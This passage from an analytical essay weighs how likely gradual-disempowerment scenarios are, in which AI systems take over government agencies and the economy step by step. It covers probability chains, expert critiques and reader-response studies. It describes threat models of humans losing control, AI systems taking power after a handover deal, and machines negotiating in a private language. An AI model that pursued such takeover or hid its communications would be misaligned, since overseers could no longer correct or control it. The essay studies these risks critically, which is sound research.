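He suggests adding up improbabilities on a logarithmic scale, where each halving of the chance adds one bit. One chance in two is 1 bit, and one chance in sixteen is 4 bits. If the two events are unrelated, the chance of both is 5 bits, or one in 32. A step with an 80% chance is about a third of a bit, so five of them add up to about 1.6 bits, which again gives a probability of 0.33. Adding bits makes it difficult for a likely step to compensate for an unlikely one, as it would if a reader averaged their probabilities.

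Yudkowsky also describes a listener who hears several strange ideas, gets evidence for one of them, and accepts the rest because they belong to the same story. Readers of a gradual failure story can make the same mistake. News that agencies already use AI to draft decisions is good evidence for step 1, but very weak evidence about whether officials will lose the ability to reverse a decision. Yudkowsky recommends taking each detail separately and asking how anyone knows it. A short reference entry, also called *Burdensome details*, adds that anything a claim leaves open "can be summed over", which is how the probabilities of the many routes add up.

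A reader who has learned this lesson may make the opposite mistake. The entry *Multiple stage fallacy* gives an example from August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages, gave Trump at best an even chance of passing each, and multiplied. By late March, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%. The original forecast may have been reasonable. The more probable error was assuming that a candidate who had already passed four difficult stages would still have only an even chance at each of the next two.

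The agency example shows how large this error can be. Suppose a reader thinks her government is equally likely to be careless or careful. A careless government has a 90% chance of taking each step, and a careful one has a 50% chance. The chance of all five steps is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.5⁵, which is 31%. If she instead uses the average chance of 70% for every step, she gets 17%. That figure is too low because it ignores that each step taken is evidence of a careless government. After four steps, the government is probably careless, and the chance of the fifth has risen to about 87%.

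Cautious people also tend to avoid extreme numbers. Yudkowsky observes that probability estimates often drift towards the middle, so a critic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Suppose we split each of the agency's five steps into two smaller ones. The probability of the whole story hasn't changed, so each smaller step should now have a chance of about 89%. A critic who is comfortable with 80% and assigns it to all ten steps will put the story at 11%, instead of the 33% she would have given the five-step version.

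The drift can raise the result as well as lower it in Costello and Watts' model of random memory errors, which also pulls answers towards 50%. With an error rate of 0.1, a reader who ought to give each of five steps a 95% chance will on average give 86%, and her product falls from 77% to 47%. But if she ought to give the last step only 5%, the errors raise her average answer for it to 14%, and the product rises from 4% to nearly 8%. Multiplying these answers therefore underrates a chain of very likely steps and can overrate a chain with one very unlikely step. Specialists disagree about which kind of chain a gradual failure story is.

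Adding up the probabilities of separate routes has a similar weakness. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that slight overestimates of many routes add up to a large overestimate of the total. Ten mutually exclusive routes with a 1% chance each come to 10%, but someone who puts each at 3% gets 30%. People rarely do this sum openly. More often, they say that something could happen in many ways and leave the listener to imagine a large total.

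Yudkowsky goes too far when he calls multiplication by stages a "doomed methodology", one he says he has never used. The chain rule is a theorem, and the mistakes come from the numbers people put into it. One surprising nomination is also weak evidence against a method, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Even rough numbers are useful, since a reader who rejects the endpoint then has to say which step she doubts.

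### Where specialists stop believing

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) was an early attempt to find out which scenarios researchers considered most likely. In August 2020, Clarke and colleagues surveyed people who worked on AI safety and governance. They invited 135 researchers, and 75 responded. Earlier surveys had instead asked how likely a catastrophe was. One from 2012–2014 found figures of around 20% among people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI and around 7% among ordinary technical researchers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*.

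*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* warned that its scenarios might overlap. If institutions weaken for twenty years and a war then finishes them off, a respondent could reasonably count the result as gradual failure, as war, or as both. The shares that respondents gave to different scenarios therefore don't divide up the total risk cleanly. A reader also objected that one question combined the danger of using AI too much with the danger of using it too little. One of the survey's three authors defended the combination, because humanity could have avoided either outcome by making different decisions, but admitted that the instructions should have made this clear. The survey advised readers to treat its results only as signposts. It is also more than six years old and predates *Gradual Disempowerment* by over four years, so it reflects an earlier stage of the debate.

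Among more recent objections, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether the most powerful people would lose control, but it accepts that people would no longer earn wages and that ordinary citizens could lose much of their influence over the state. Some people would still own the companies and the machines, and AI systems could invest on their behalf. If those systems were aligned, meaning they reliably did what the people in charge of them wanted, power would become extremely concentrated among a few humans. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has similarly replied to Kulveit and colleagues that aligned AI systems would prevent the outcome they describe.

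The post also contains a number that is easy to misquote. Its author guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power even though technical alignment has been solved are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The guess leaves out stories of gradual failure in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power, which the author treats as a separate possibility and finds more interesting. It is also a ratio, not an absolute probability, and comes from notes the author describes as very rough.

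Members of Kulveit's team replied in the comments. One rejected the picture of a few dozen people who control states and large companies, arguing that the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than it serves them. For example, the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money. The authority still acts in his name, but he no longer makes the decisions. On this view, a government's AI systems would serve its interests as an institution, and its human leaders would end up approving whatever they were given.

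Another commenter pointed out that kings didn't lose their powers quietly. Charles I of England was executed after he tried to rule against Parliament, James II lost his throne, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. If AI systems gained power in this way, the story would look more like a takeover. The example is good evidence that a formal title can outlast the power behind it, but weaker evidence that the people who hold power would give it up without a fight.

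The dispute over money is also about the state. The critic expects people who own capital to stay rich. The replies answer that the state enforces both property rights and taxes, so people who have lost their wages depend more on its goodwill. A commenter writing on behalf of an absent member of the team pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. A population that lives entirely off investments or payments could lose everything through a single change in the law. But this argument shows only that people would be vulnerable. Somebody would still have to take their property, and if other humans took it, power would again be concentrated among humans.

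A second member of the team replied that leaders might foresee the danger and go ahead anyway. A ruler might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI system take over afterwards. If some rulers took such deals, those who refused would fall behind. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to divide the benefits, and there may be no obviously fair division. This reply makes the last step easier to imagine, but it relies on nearly all powerful people making the same bad bargain.

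Part of the disagreement is about how to classify the same future. The second member of the team expects safe AI systems to perform worse than unsafe ones, so competition would discourage people from using the safe ones even after researchers had learned how to build them. He or she counts this as gradual disempowerment. The critic would rather call it competitive pressure to hand power to misaligned AI, and says the argument is convincing when described that way. One of them might therefore count a catastrophe as gradual failure while the other counts it as misalignment. The tenfold ratio depends on how they classify outcomes as well as on what they expect to happen.

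To test the objection, the critic tried to write the strongest possible version of the story, in which hundreds of company owners, laboratory leaders and officials have to coordinate. None of them expects to die, and their beliefs have shifted so that they no longer see the handover as a loss. The critic, a specialist who accepts the mechanism, found this version more convincing than expected but still thought that changes on such a scale were unlikely, and found it even harder to believe that people would let everyone die.

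### Missing resistance

Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises doubts about earlier steps in the chain. His paper *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. He says these accounts include only feedback that reinforces the danger and leave out feedback that would slow or stop it, so the societies they describe slide towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition".

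Jedlička has historical reasons to expect workers to resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers whose jobs AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise. Jedlička imagines politics dividing between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has displaced.

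He also doubts that the decline would be the same everywhere. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws, welfare systems and relations between business and the state, but Kulveit and colleagues need the loss of influence to be global and permanent. Suppose each of these three blocs has a one in three chance of failing, meaning that its people permanently lose their influence. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all three fail is only about 4%. Competition could raise this figure substantially, because a bloc that keeps its human officials and workers may fall behind one that doesn't. If the first bloc's failure raised the chance of the second to 70%, and both failures raised the chance of the third to 80%, the chance that all three fail would be about 19%.

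Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt, although Jedlička considers their treatment marginal. They expect AI-equipped security forces to be able to contain it. They could also answer his appeal to history with their wider argument, since strikes and mutinies lose much of their force once nobody depends on workers or soldiers. This is a good reason to doubt that past resistance is a guide to the last steps, but a much weaker reason to discount resistance in the early steps, when the agency still needs its caseworkers to sign the drafts.

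Jedlička does not claim to refute the gradual scenarios. He says that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. He also admits that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them. Early agreement between a story and the news is therefore hard to interpret, because a smooth decline and one that ends in revolution could begin with the same ordinary steps.

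His idea of a "social singularity" makes it harder to assign the story a fixed probability. He uses the term for the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI become strong enough to change how societies develop or govern it, possibly before the technology arrives. If a story of gradual failure persuades enough people to resist, their resistance can help prevent that failure. The chance of the later steps then depends partly on how many people believe the story.

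### What the early steps tell us about the last one

Suppose two readers both give each of the agency's first four steps a 95% chance. The first reader thinks the fifth step would then have a 50% chance, and the second thinks it would have a 0.5% chance. They agree about the four steps that resemble the news, but the first gives the whole story a 41% chance and the second gives it 0.4%. The second reader can honestly say she finds four of the five steps believable. If those four then happen exactly as described, and she learns nothing else from them, her estimate for the whole story rises only to 0.5%.

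She should change her mind further if the way the earlier steps happened affects how likely the last one is. If the agency ignored its own auditors, or the courts declined to look inside the system, that would be evidence of a careless government, and the fifth step would become more likely, just as later stages did for Trump. If the agency instead kept a trained staff who overturned hundreds of machine decisions a year, the fifth step would look less likely than before, even though the first four had happened. She can therefore learn more from how often agencies reverse AI decisions, and whether any agency has taken a task back, than from how often they adopt AI.

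## Why might a slow decline fail to alarm?

Most people have no reason to watch how often a benefits agency reverses its machine's decisions, so the agency could get worse for years without alarming them. Writers often illustrate this with a frog that boils to death in slowly heated water, although real frogs generally leave. The zoologist Victor Hutchison, who studied how amphibians respond to heat, said that a frog in slowly warming water becomes more and more active and jumps out if it can. A few nineteenth-century physiologists reported that frogs would stay if the heating was slow enough, but even if they were right, the behavior of frogs isn't evidence of how people respond to changes in a government office.

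The frog image also conflates failing to notice a decline with failing to be alarmed by it. Like the frog, a claimant who deals with the agency for fifteen years lives through the decline. She meets each change months or years after the last, with other things on her mind, and may forget that a person once read her file. Someone reading the story gets from the first draft to the loss of control in ten minutes, and the writer tells her that it is a loss, so she will almost certainly notice it but may still not be alarmed.

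Most of the relevant experiments are about noticing. They help explain why a society might not react to a decline, but are weaker evidence about why readers might stay calm.

### Small changes that escape notice

The experiment that seems to fit the agency best has lost the support of one of its two authors. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) paid 76 people to check estimates of the money in jars of pennies. Each person saw a photograph of a jar holding about $10, with an estimate below it. To approve the estimate, they had to sign a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10%. Approving earned them 4% of the estimate, but the computer checked one time in ten, and they lost $5 if they had approved a figure that was too far out. Approving a false estimate of $14 therefore earned 56 cents and cost an average of 50 cents in penalties, which made it slightly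 more profitable than rejecting it.

For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the eleventh round. From then on, both groups saw the same estimates. People who had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of them, compared with 24% for those who had seen the jump.

In a second experiment, participants reviewed 12 estimates and then guessed the contents of four jars themselves. Their guesses averaged $11.14 after a gradual rise and $10.23 after a jump. The difference suggested that the gradual rise had shifted their idea of what such a jar holds, though not nearly as far as $14.

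These results should now carry almost no weight. In a statement from February 2025, Max Bazerman writes that he has lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stands by them. He took part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and it did not confirm the original results. His statement appears on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers who published with Francesca Gino record who handled the data. According to the site, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and her co-author never had the raw data.

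The design is still worth knowing because it closely matches the caseworker's position at step 1. She signs drafts that somebody else wrote, she gets through more work if she approves them, and a check is unlikely. The failed replication leaves open whether she would object later if the drafts slowly became harsher than if they became harsh overnight, so we need other evidence to answer that.

Vision research, which Gino and Bazerman cited as a source of their idea, has found that people often miss changes that happen slowly in front of their eyes. This finding doesn't depend on the jar experiments. In a survey of Floridians, many could not detect that their local temperatures had risen over five years. Their sense of the risk from climate change followed their beliefs and politics more closely than it followed measured temperatures.

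A gradual change can also affect people's own behavior. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes separate experiments in which some participants had opportunities to cheat that started small and grew. They cheated at twice the rate of people in the other conditions. A caseworker might similarly read every draft in January, skim them by summer and sign them unread by Christmas. The agency would then have reached step 2 in practice before anybody announced it. But the experiments are about how people slide into misconduct themselves, which is different from overlooking a change in someone else's conduct.

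People have trouble noticing a slow change in real life because they have to compare the present with a past they only half remember. Readers of a story have very little of this trouble, because they read about the past only a few pages earlier.

### Trends and breaks

How a slow change is presented also affects how people see it. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told participants about Townsville, an invented town with cold winters and a lake where people skate. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other half saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen completely each year. The researchers made the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends over time. They recruited 799 people and analysed the answers of 766.

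People who saw the freezing record gave the effect of climate change on the town an average rating of 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, while people who saw temperatures gave it 6.6. The first group also thought the temperature had changed more (7.3 against 6.6), although only the second group had seen any temperatures. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 440 people, and again when they drew a trend line through the temperatures in case people had missed the rise. With records from five real lakes, the ratings were 7.76 from people who saw freezing records and 6.71 from people who saw temperatures.

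The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports a dependable but modest difference of 0.40 standard deviations in the main experiment. If the ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 61% chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the freezing record would give a higher rating than one who saw temperatures. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

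Liu and colleagues think that the freezing record makes people see a sudden break where there isn't one. In a second experiment, they showed people graphs that all came from steady trends and asked whether the graph contained a point that departed sharply from the usual pattern. Of the people who saw the freezing record, 73% said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. People who saw a break also rated the effect of climate change higher, at 7.65 against 6.7 for everyone else. This is only a correlation, and people who already thought the change was serious may have been more likely to see a break.

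To find out why a steady trend might look broken, Liu and colleagues wrote a statistical model that looks for the year in which a series changed. For each year *i*, it uses Bayes' rule:

*P*(change at *i* | data) ∝ *P*(data | change at *i*) × *P*(change at *i*).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The model starts by treating every year as equally likely to be the turning point. It then gives more probability to the years that would best explain the data if the record had followed one pattern before that year and another after it. Ordinary variation between winters can account for much of a small shift in temperature, so the model spreads the probability over many years. A yes-or-no record has no such separate variation, so the model tends to treat a run of unfrozen years as a change in the underlying rate. Like the participants, it identified particular years more firmly when it analysed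 the freezing records.

A series of yes-or-no answers can reveal little about the pace of a decline. In an invented record from the agency, officials overturn at least one machine decision in years 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 of a decade, and none in the other years. If the yearly chance of an overturned decision fell steadily from 95% in the first year to 5% in the tenth, the probability of exactly this record would be about 1.4%. If the chance were five in seven for seven years and then zero, the probability would be about 1.5%. The record fits a slow decline and a sudden collapse almost equally well, but the three empty years at the end make it look like a collapse.

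Another possible explanation for the lake result is that losing the chance to skate upsets people more than a rising line does. To test this, Liu and colleagues gave 200 people the same yes-or-no data under different labels, either "froze" and "did not freeze" or above and below 29 degrees Fahrenheit. The emotional labels made some difference when the trend was hard to see, but people gave similar ratings under both sets of labels when it was clear.

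A similar effect appears in judgments unrelated to graphs or the climate. *Perceiving Attitude Change* reports six main experiments and several smaller ones, with 2,880 participants in total, on how people judge changes in someone else's opinion. Participants thought a change from negative to positive was larger than an equal change that stayed on one side, such as from very negative to slightly negative.

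A writer could report that the share of claims the agency decided by machine rose from 40% to 97% over fifteen years, or that this was the first year in which no official overturned a decision. If the lake result carries over, readers should find the second report more serious. The five-step version already consists of changes like this, because at each step somebody stops doing something altogether. Its readers therefore see clear breaks that a claimant might never see, which is a reason to expect the story to be more alarming than the claimant's experience.

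This falls well short of showing that gradual stories fail to alarm people. Participants who saw the steady temperature line still rated the impact at 6.6 out of 10. The ratings also measured only impact, and someone can think that a lake town has changed a great deal without feeling that anyone must act this year. Liu and colleagues point out that their participants took in eighty years of data in one sitting, whereas people experience climate change gradually. That limitation is an advantage for this report, since readers of a story also get the whole decline at once. An experimenter could test whether the timing matters by giving some readers all five steps of the agency story together and others one step a week.

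### Dread

In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power. Participants judged how risky each one was, whether people choose the risk, whether they can control it and how soon the harm appears. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic explains that most of these qualities fall into two groups. A hazard rates high on "dread" if it seems uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and able to kill many people at once. It rates high on "unknown risk" if it is new, hard to observe and slow to do harm.

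Dread was more closely related to how people judged hazards. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of risk experts ranked it twentieth.

Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* applies the idea to pace. People tend to fear plane crashes, which kill many people suddenly and in one place, more than heart disease, which kills hundreds of thousands more, but one at a time and in different places. The harm from a slow failure of the benefits system would be spread out more like deaths from heart disease. One claimant might lose her flat in March and another, two hundred miles away, might go without medicine in June, so reporters would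 have no one scene to film that showed the whole failure. Kasirzadeh's accumulative story avoids this problem by ending with a blackout.

But a sudden death toll is only one source of dread. Slovic also lists threats to future generations, risks that are hard to reduce and risks that people don't choose to take. A permanent loss of human influence has all three features. On his account, the early steps of a gradual story should therefore arouse little dread and its endpoint a lot, provided that readers believe the endpoint and can picture it. Readers who stay calm may have stopped believing the story before it reached that endpoint.

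Slovic's point about familiarity matters more for the claimed trade-off. A train crash can kill many people without disturbing many beyond the victims' families and friends, because everyone understands trains and they learn little from a crash about what will happen next. A small accident in a poorly understood system, such as a nuclear reactor, can cause an enormous reaction because people take it as a warning of worse to come. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter regulation and made the public more hostile to nuclear power.

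Suppose the agency's system wrongly refuses 300 claims in one month because of an error in a form. Readers have seen public bodies make mistakes like this, and they will probably treat it like the train crash. They may be much more disturbed if the system wrongly refuses only three claims after bargaining with another machine in a private language. The pace is the same in both cases, but the second is less familiar. Slovic's observation is therefore some of the better support for the claim that mundane steps lower urgency.

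This support is still indirect, because Slovic compared different hazards, and nuclear power differs from trains in many ways besides familiarity. No participant in these studies read two versions of the same accident. The ratings also don't show whether people fear a hazard because it has the features of dread, or attribute those features to it because they already fear it.

### Distance

Another common explanation is that people care less about harms that seem far away. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed the best-known theory of such distance, construal level theory. In this theory, an event can be distant because it would happen much later, somewhere else, or to other people, or because it might not happen at all. The more distant an event is, the more abstractly people think about it. For example, a student may think of reading a science fiction book tomorrow as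 turning pages, but of reading one next year as broadening her horizons.

The theory doesn't clearly predict that distance makes people calmer. That prediction also requires abstract thoughts to move people less than concrete ones. This may be true, since it is easier to feel something for a woman who can't pay her rent than for "reduced institutional accountability". But abstract thinking also directs attention to why something matters and away from the practical difficulties, so a reader who cares about democracy might object more strongly to unaccountable machines in 2045 than to a computer system that would clear a backlog by Easter.

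The evidence that distance produces abstract thinking looks weaker than it once did. In 2015, Soderberg and colleagues combined the results of 267 experiments and found a reliable, medium-sized effect. Such averages can be too high if researchers publish their successes but not their failures. In 2022, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues re-examined the experiments with statistical corrections for this problem and concluded that both the evidence and the size of the effects had been substantially overestimated. Relying mainly on this theory to explain readers' calm would therefore be unwise.

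Even if the theory were sound, it would not imply that gradual stories are less alarming than takeover stories. Psychological closeness, or how near a risk feels to a reader's own life, time and place, is probably greatest at the beginning of the agency story, because the reader's own benefits office may already use AI to draft letters. Each later step is further off and less certain, whereas a robot coup is distant from the start. If closeness alarms people, the gradual story should alarm them more at first, but the events that feel closest also do the least harm.

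### Every step helps somebody

Many of the early steps are also real improvements, whereas a river's pollution brings no benefit to the people who swim in it. If the agency let its system decide, the woman who waited eight months for a disability decision would get hers in a day, and an appeal that used to take a year might take a week. Only the fifth step, the loss of control, benefits nobody.

The harm is harder to see. Caseworkers who stop deciding claims lose the ability to do so gradually, and claimants don't notice the loss until something goes wrong. A claimant asked each year whether the service has improved could truthfully say yes four times in a row.

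David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects something similar on a much larger scale. "In the short run, this probably looks really good for the average human," he told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025. He expects almost all goods and services to get much cheaper and many services to get better. Politicians who rely on AI advisers may also represent their voters better for a while. People might have little influence but live comfortably for a long time, in what he imagines as luxury apartments, while machines run an economy that keeps doubling in size.

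In Duvenaud's account, the frightening part starts when that economy has grown so much that some basic resource, perhaps land or energy, becomes scarce again and people have to compete with machines for it. He imagines a family living on an acre of land, which others come to see as criminally wasteful because it could support millions of artificial beings instead. He admits that this is one of the less certain parts of the story, and that people might keep receiving a small share of the wealth forever.

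The benefits could keep people calm by making the danger seem smaller than it is. Surveys of risk have repeatedly found that people who think a technology is very useful also tend to think it less dangerous. People would be wrong to think an agency safe just because its service is good, since useful things can be very dangerous. But they may also be weighing the benefits correctly. A reader who accepts a small risk of later trouble to wait a day instead of eight months hasn't overlooked anything. Her calm would be a failure only if the later risk was large enough to outweigh the benefit, which depends on how likely the endpoint is.

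People can also see the change coming and be unable to stop it. Duvenaud compares future citizens with the English landowners of the Industrial Revolution, who had political connections and knew many of the new industrialists, but most of the new wealth went to other people. He expects voters to fear for their jobs and elect politicians who promise to keep humans in charge. Competition with other countries would then prevent those politicians from keeping their promises, repeatedly frustrating voters. In this scenario the decline is gradual and people are still worried, so a society's failure to stop a decline is weak evidence that the decline didn't alarm it.

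Duvenaud predicts good years at first, but still puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80%. His example shows that a person can accept that the decline would begin pleasantly and still be alarmed by how it ends. But he is a specialist who has spent years on the ending, so his reaction is a poor guide to how ordinary readers would react, and he may have become alarmed before he worked out the beginning.

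### Evidence that people notice decline quickly

Some research suggests that people are, if anything, too quick to think that things are getting worse. In 2017, the psychologists Ed O'Brien and Nadav Klein published ten studies of how much evidence people need before they decide that something has changed. Pacific Standard's *Negativity Can Be Pretty Human, Turns Out* reports that people needed less evidence to conclude that a decline was permanent than that an improvement was. They tended to dismiss signs of improvement as flukes.

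This counts against the idea that slow declines fail to alarm people. Claimants may put three months of shorter waiting times at the agency down to luck, but conclude from three months of worse decisions that the system is broken. A few cruel refusals reported in the local paper could outweigh years of quicker service, so the improvements would also do less to keep people calm.

However, O'Brien and Klein compared decline with improvement, not slow decline with sudden decline. People could notice any decline sooner than an equal improvement and still notice a sudden decline sooner than a slow one. The comparison also applies only to changes people can see. Claimants can see how long they wait and whether they get their money. They cannot see whether any official could still decide a claim without the machine, so they may never see the few bad signs that would have convinced them.

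*When Small Signs of Change Add Up*, a review of research on tipping points, opens with everyday questions, such as how many loveless nights mean a relationship is in trouble and when repeated patterns in the climate or the economy call for a response. Conditions fluctuate from day to day, so people have to judge when a change is lasting, and their own situation and surroundings affect that judgment. A gradual story removes much of this difficulty because the writer has already decided which changes will last.

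O'Brien (2024) proposes that people's perception of change depends on both the evidence in front of them and whether responding would be worth the trouble. O'Brien didn't develop this theory for stories about AI, but it suggests another reason a slow decline might go unnoticed. At step 1, a claimant who notices that the letters have become harsher can call the caseworker who signed hers. By step 4, her complaint would go to another machine, so she has less reason to look closely at whether the decisions are getting worse.

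## What have studies of readers found about AI risk messages?

Researchers have shown people campaign messages, headlines, short definitions, essays and a public lecture about AI risk. No known study has given readers a complete gradual failure story and asked what they thought of it. The existing studies are still useful because some of their material describes familiar harms, such as job loss, and some describes human extinction. But job loss and extinction differ in much more than familiarity, so these studies can't test either claim cleanly.

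### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 people answered 15 questions online, using a method called maximum difference scaling. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and people picked the most and least compelling.

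Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also did well, and those about weapons did moderately well. People were more likely to pick the other three themes as least persuasive, and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues describe existential risk as the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

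Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen message could change a theme's score a lot. The mental health theme did poorly largely because of the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme would have averaged zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. The three messages about children got similar scores, so that theme's result probably depends less on the wording.

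The method measures only relative preference, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had made people want to sign a petition. The ranking could be the same whether 60% of people would sign after reading about jobs and 50% after reading about extinction, or 6% and 5%. Nobody in the survey had to sign anything, and people may be poor judges of what would make them act.

Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, and the paper recommends that campaigns begin with everyday harms. The result suits their strategy. However, they also worry about extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail.

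The messages about jobs and children did well even though they described familiar events, which is some evidence against the second claim, that mundane steps lower urgency. It isn't a direct test, because the themes differ in endpoint as well as familiarity. A message about jobs describes a harm well short of catastrophe, while a message about extinction goes straight to the catastrophe. None of the 18 messages told a story that moved gradually from ordinary steps to its endpoint.

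Familiarity can't be the whole reason that the messages about jobs succeeded, because messages about inequality and mental health, which are also familiar subjects, did much worse. Trippenbach and colleagues think that people engage more with information they can relate to their own lives. They also suggest that people avoid reminders of death and underestimate exponential growth, both of which would weaken messages about extinction. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms affects how people respond to AI risk.

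The messages about children also did well among people without children, so a harm can be personally relevant without threatening the reader herself. It may be enough that she can easily imagine it happening to someone she cares about. She can do this with a message about jobs, but a message about inequality may not bring anyone in particular to mind.

### Worry about losing control

The nearest thing to a comparison between gradual failure and takeover comes from two items in a longer questionnaire. Travis M. reports in *Study Report* that the website Clearer Thinking surveyed 403 people in the United States in October 2025. Respondents rated how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). The problems appeared one at a time and in random order.

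One of them was that people would cede more and more control to AI systems. Under the survey's definition, these systems would run more and more of society, leaving humans with less agency and less control over decisions and the future. Another was superintelligence, which the survey defined as a hypothetical AI that far surpasses humans in every domain and gains the power to shape civilisation, perhaps harmfully. The first is close to a one-sentence gradual failure story, and the second is closer to a takeover story, although its definition doesn't mention speed.

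Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control took the first three places, with job losses fourth. Ceding control ranked seventh and superintelligence thirteenth. The statistical margins around those two averages overlap, so the ranking doesn't establish that people worry more about gradual failure than about takeover. Travis M. warns against reading much into the order of such items and treats most of the list as a broad middle group. Because the same people rated both problems, analyzing the difference between each person's two ratings would be a more sensitive test than comparing the margins, but the article doesn't report that test.

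The wording could also explain some of the gap. The survey called superintelligence "hypothetical" but described the transfer of control as a process. A person who worried equally about both might rate superintelligence lower only because of the word "hypothetical".

The average rating for every problem except AI suffering was above 2, or "somewhat concerned". A gradual loss of control therefore worried people, at least when a survey described it in one sentence. This is evidence against the strongest version of the popular opinion, that gradual failure leaves people calm. It doesn't test the second claim, because respondents were asked how concerned they were, not whether anyone needed to act now.

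The survey also included an experiment on the effect of detail. One group of 200 people read only the short definitions, while another 203 also read longer descriptions with examples. For ceding control, the longer text was a short story of gradual change. It began with familiar software that chooses advertisements and videos, then extended the trend until people had less and less control over their own lives and the future.

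Across all 16 problems, the longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Travis M. suggests that people may already have had settled views, or been so concerned that more information could add little. But a study with about 200 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.28 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a smaller one. The average also combines very different kinds of text. The description of superintelligence ended with the possible death of all life on Earth, while the one of low-quality content was about poor search results. The extra detail might have raised concern about some problems and lowered it about others. The effect on ceding control alone would be far more informative, but the article gives only the average for all 16.

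People in this survey worried more about AI's effects on society than on their own lives. 55% chose one of the two highest levels of concern for society, compared with 35% for their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves than about society. This seems to conflict with the idea that people worry most about what is closest to them. It could still be consistent with the success of the messages about jobs, because people may worry about society in general but act only when they can picture who will suffer.

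Other polls also suggest that many people are worried about AI but don't treat it as urgent. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But in the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, people ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

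### Do warnings about extinction persuade people?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from problems that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants, mostly in the United States. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in content but not in style. Participants read five texts about existential risks, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits. A control group read none.

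In the third and largest experiment, 4,800 people separately rated whether AI could cause each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. They thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that the present harms were more likely. This weakly supports the first claim, that familiar events make a story more plausible. Biased decisions and misinformation already exist, while an existential catastrophe requires much more to go wrong, so people could have rated present harms as more likely because they are, whether or not familiarity has any effect. The ten-year limit on the likelihood question would also exclude a decline that takes fifteen years.

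The impact ratings are harder to explain. People rated existential risks about as significant as present harms, even though a catastrophe for all of humanity should be worse than biased software. Perhaps they rated everything so high that they couldn't rate existential risks much higher, or found it hard to rate the impact of something they didn't expect to happen. If this also happens with stories, simply stating a catastrophic endpoint may not make readers feel how bad it would be.

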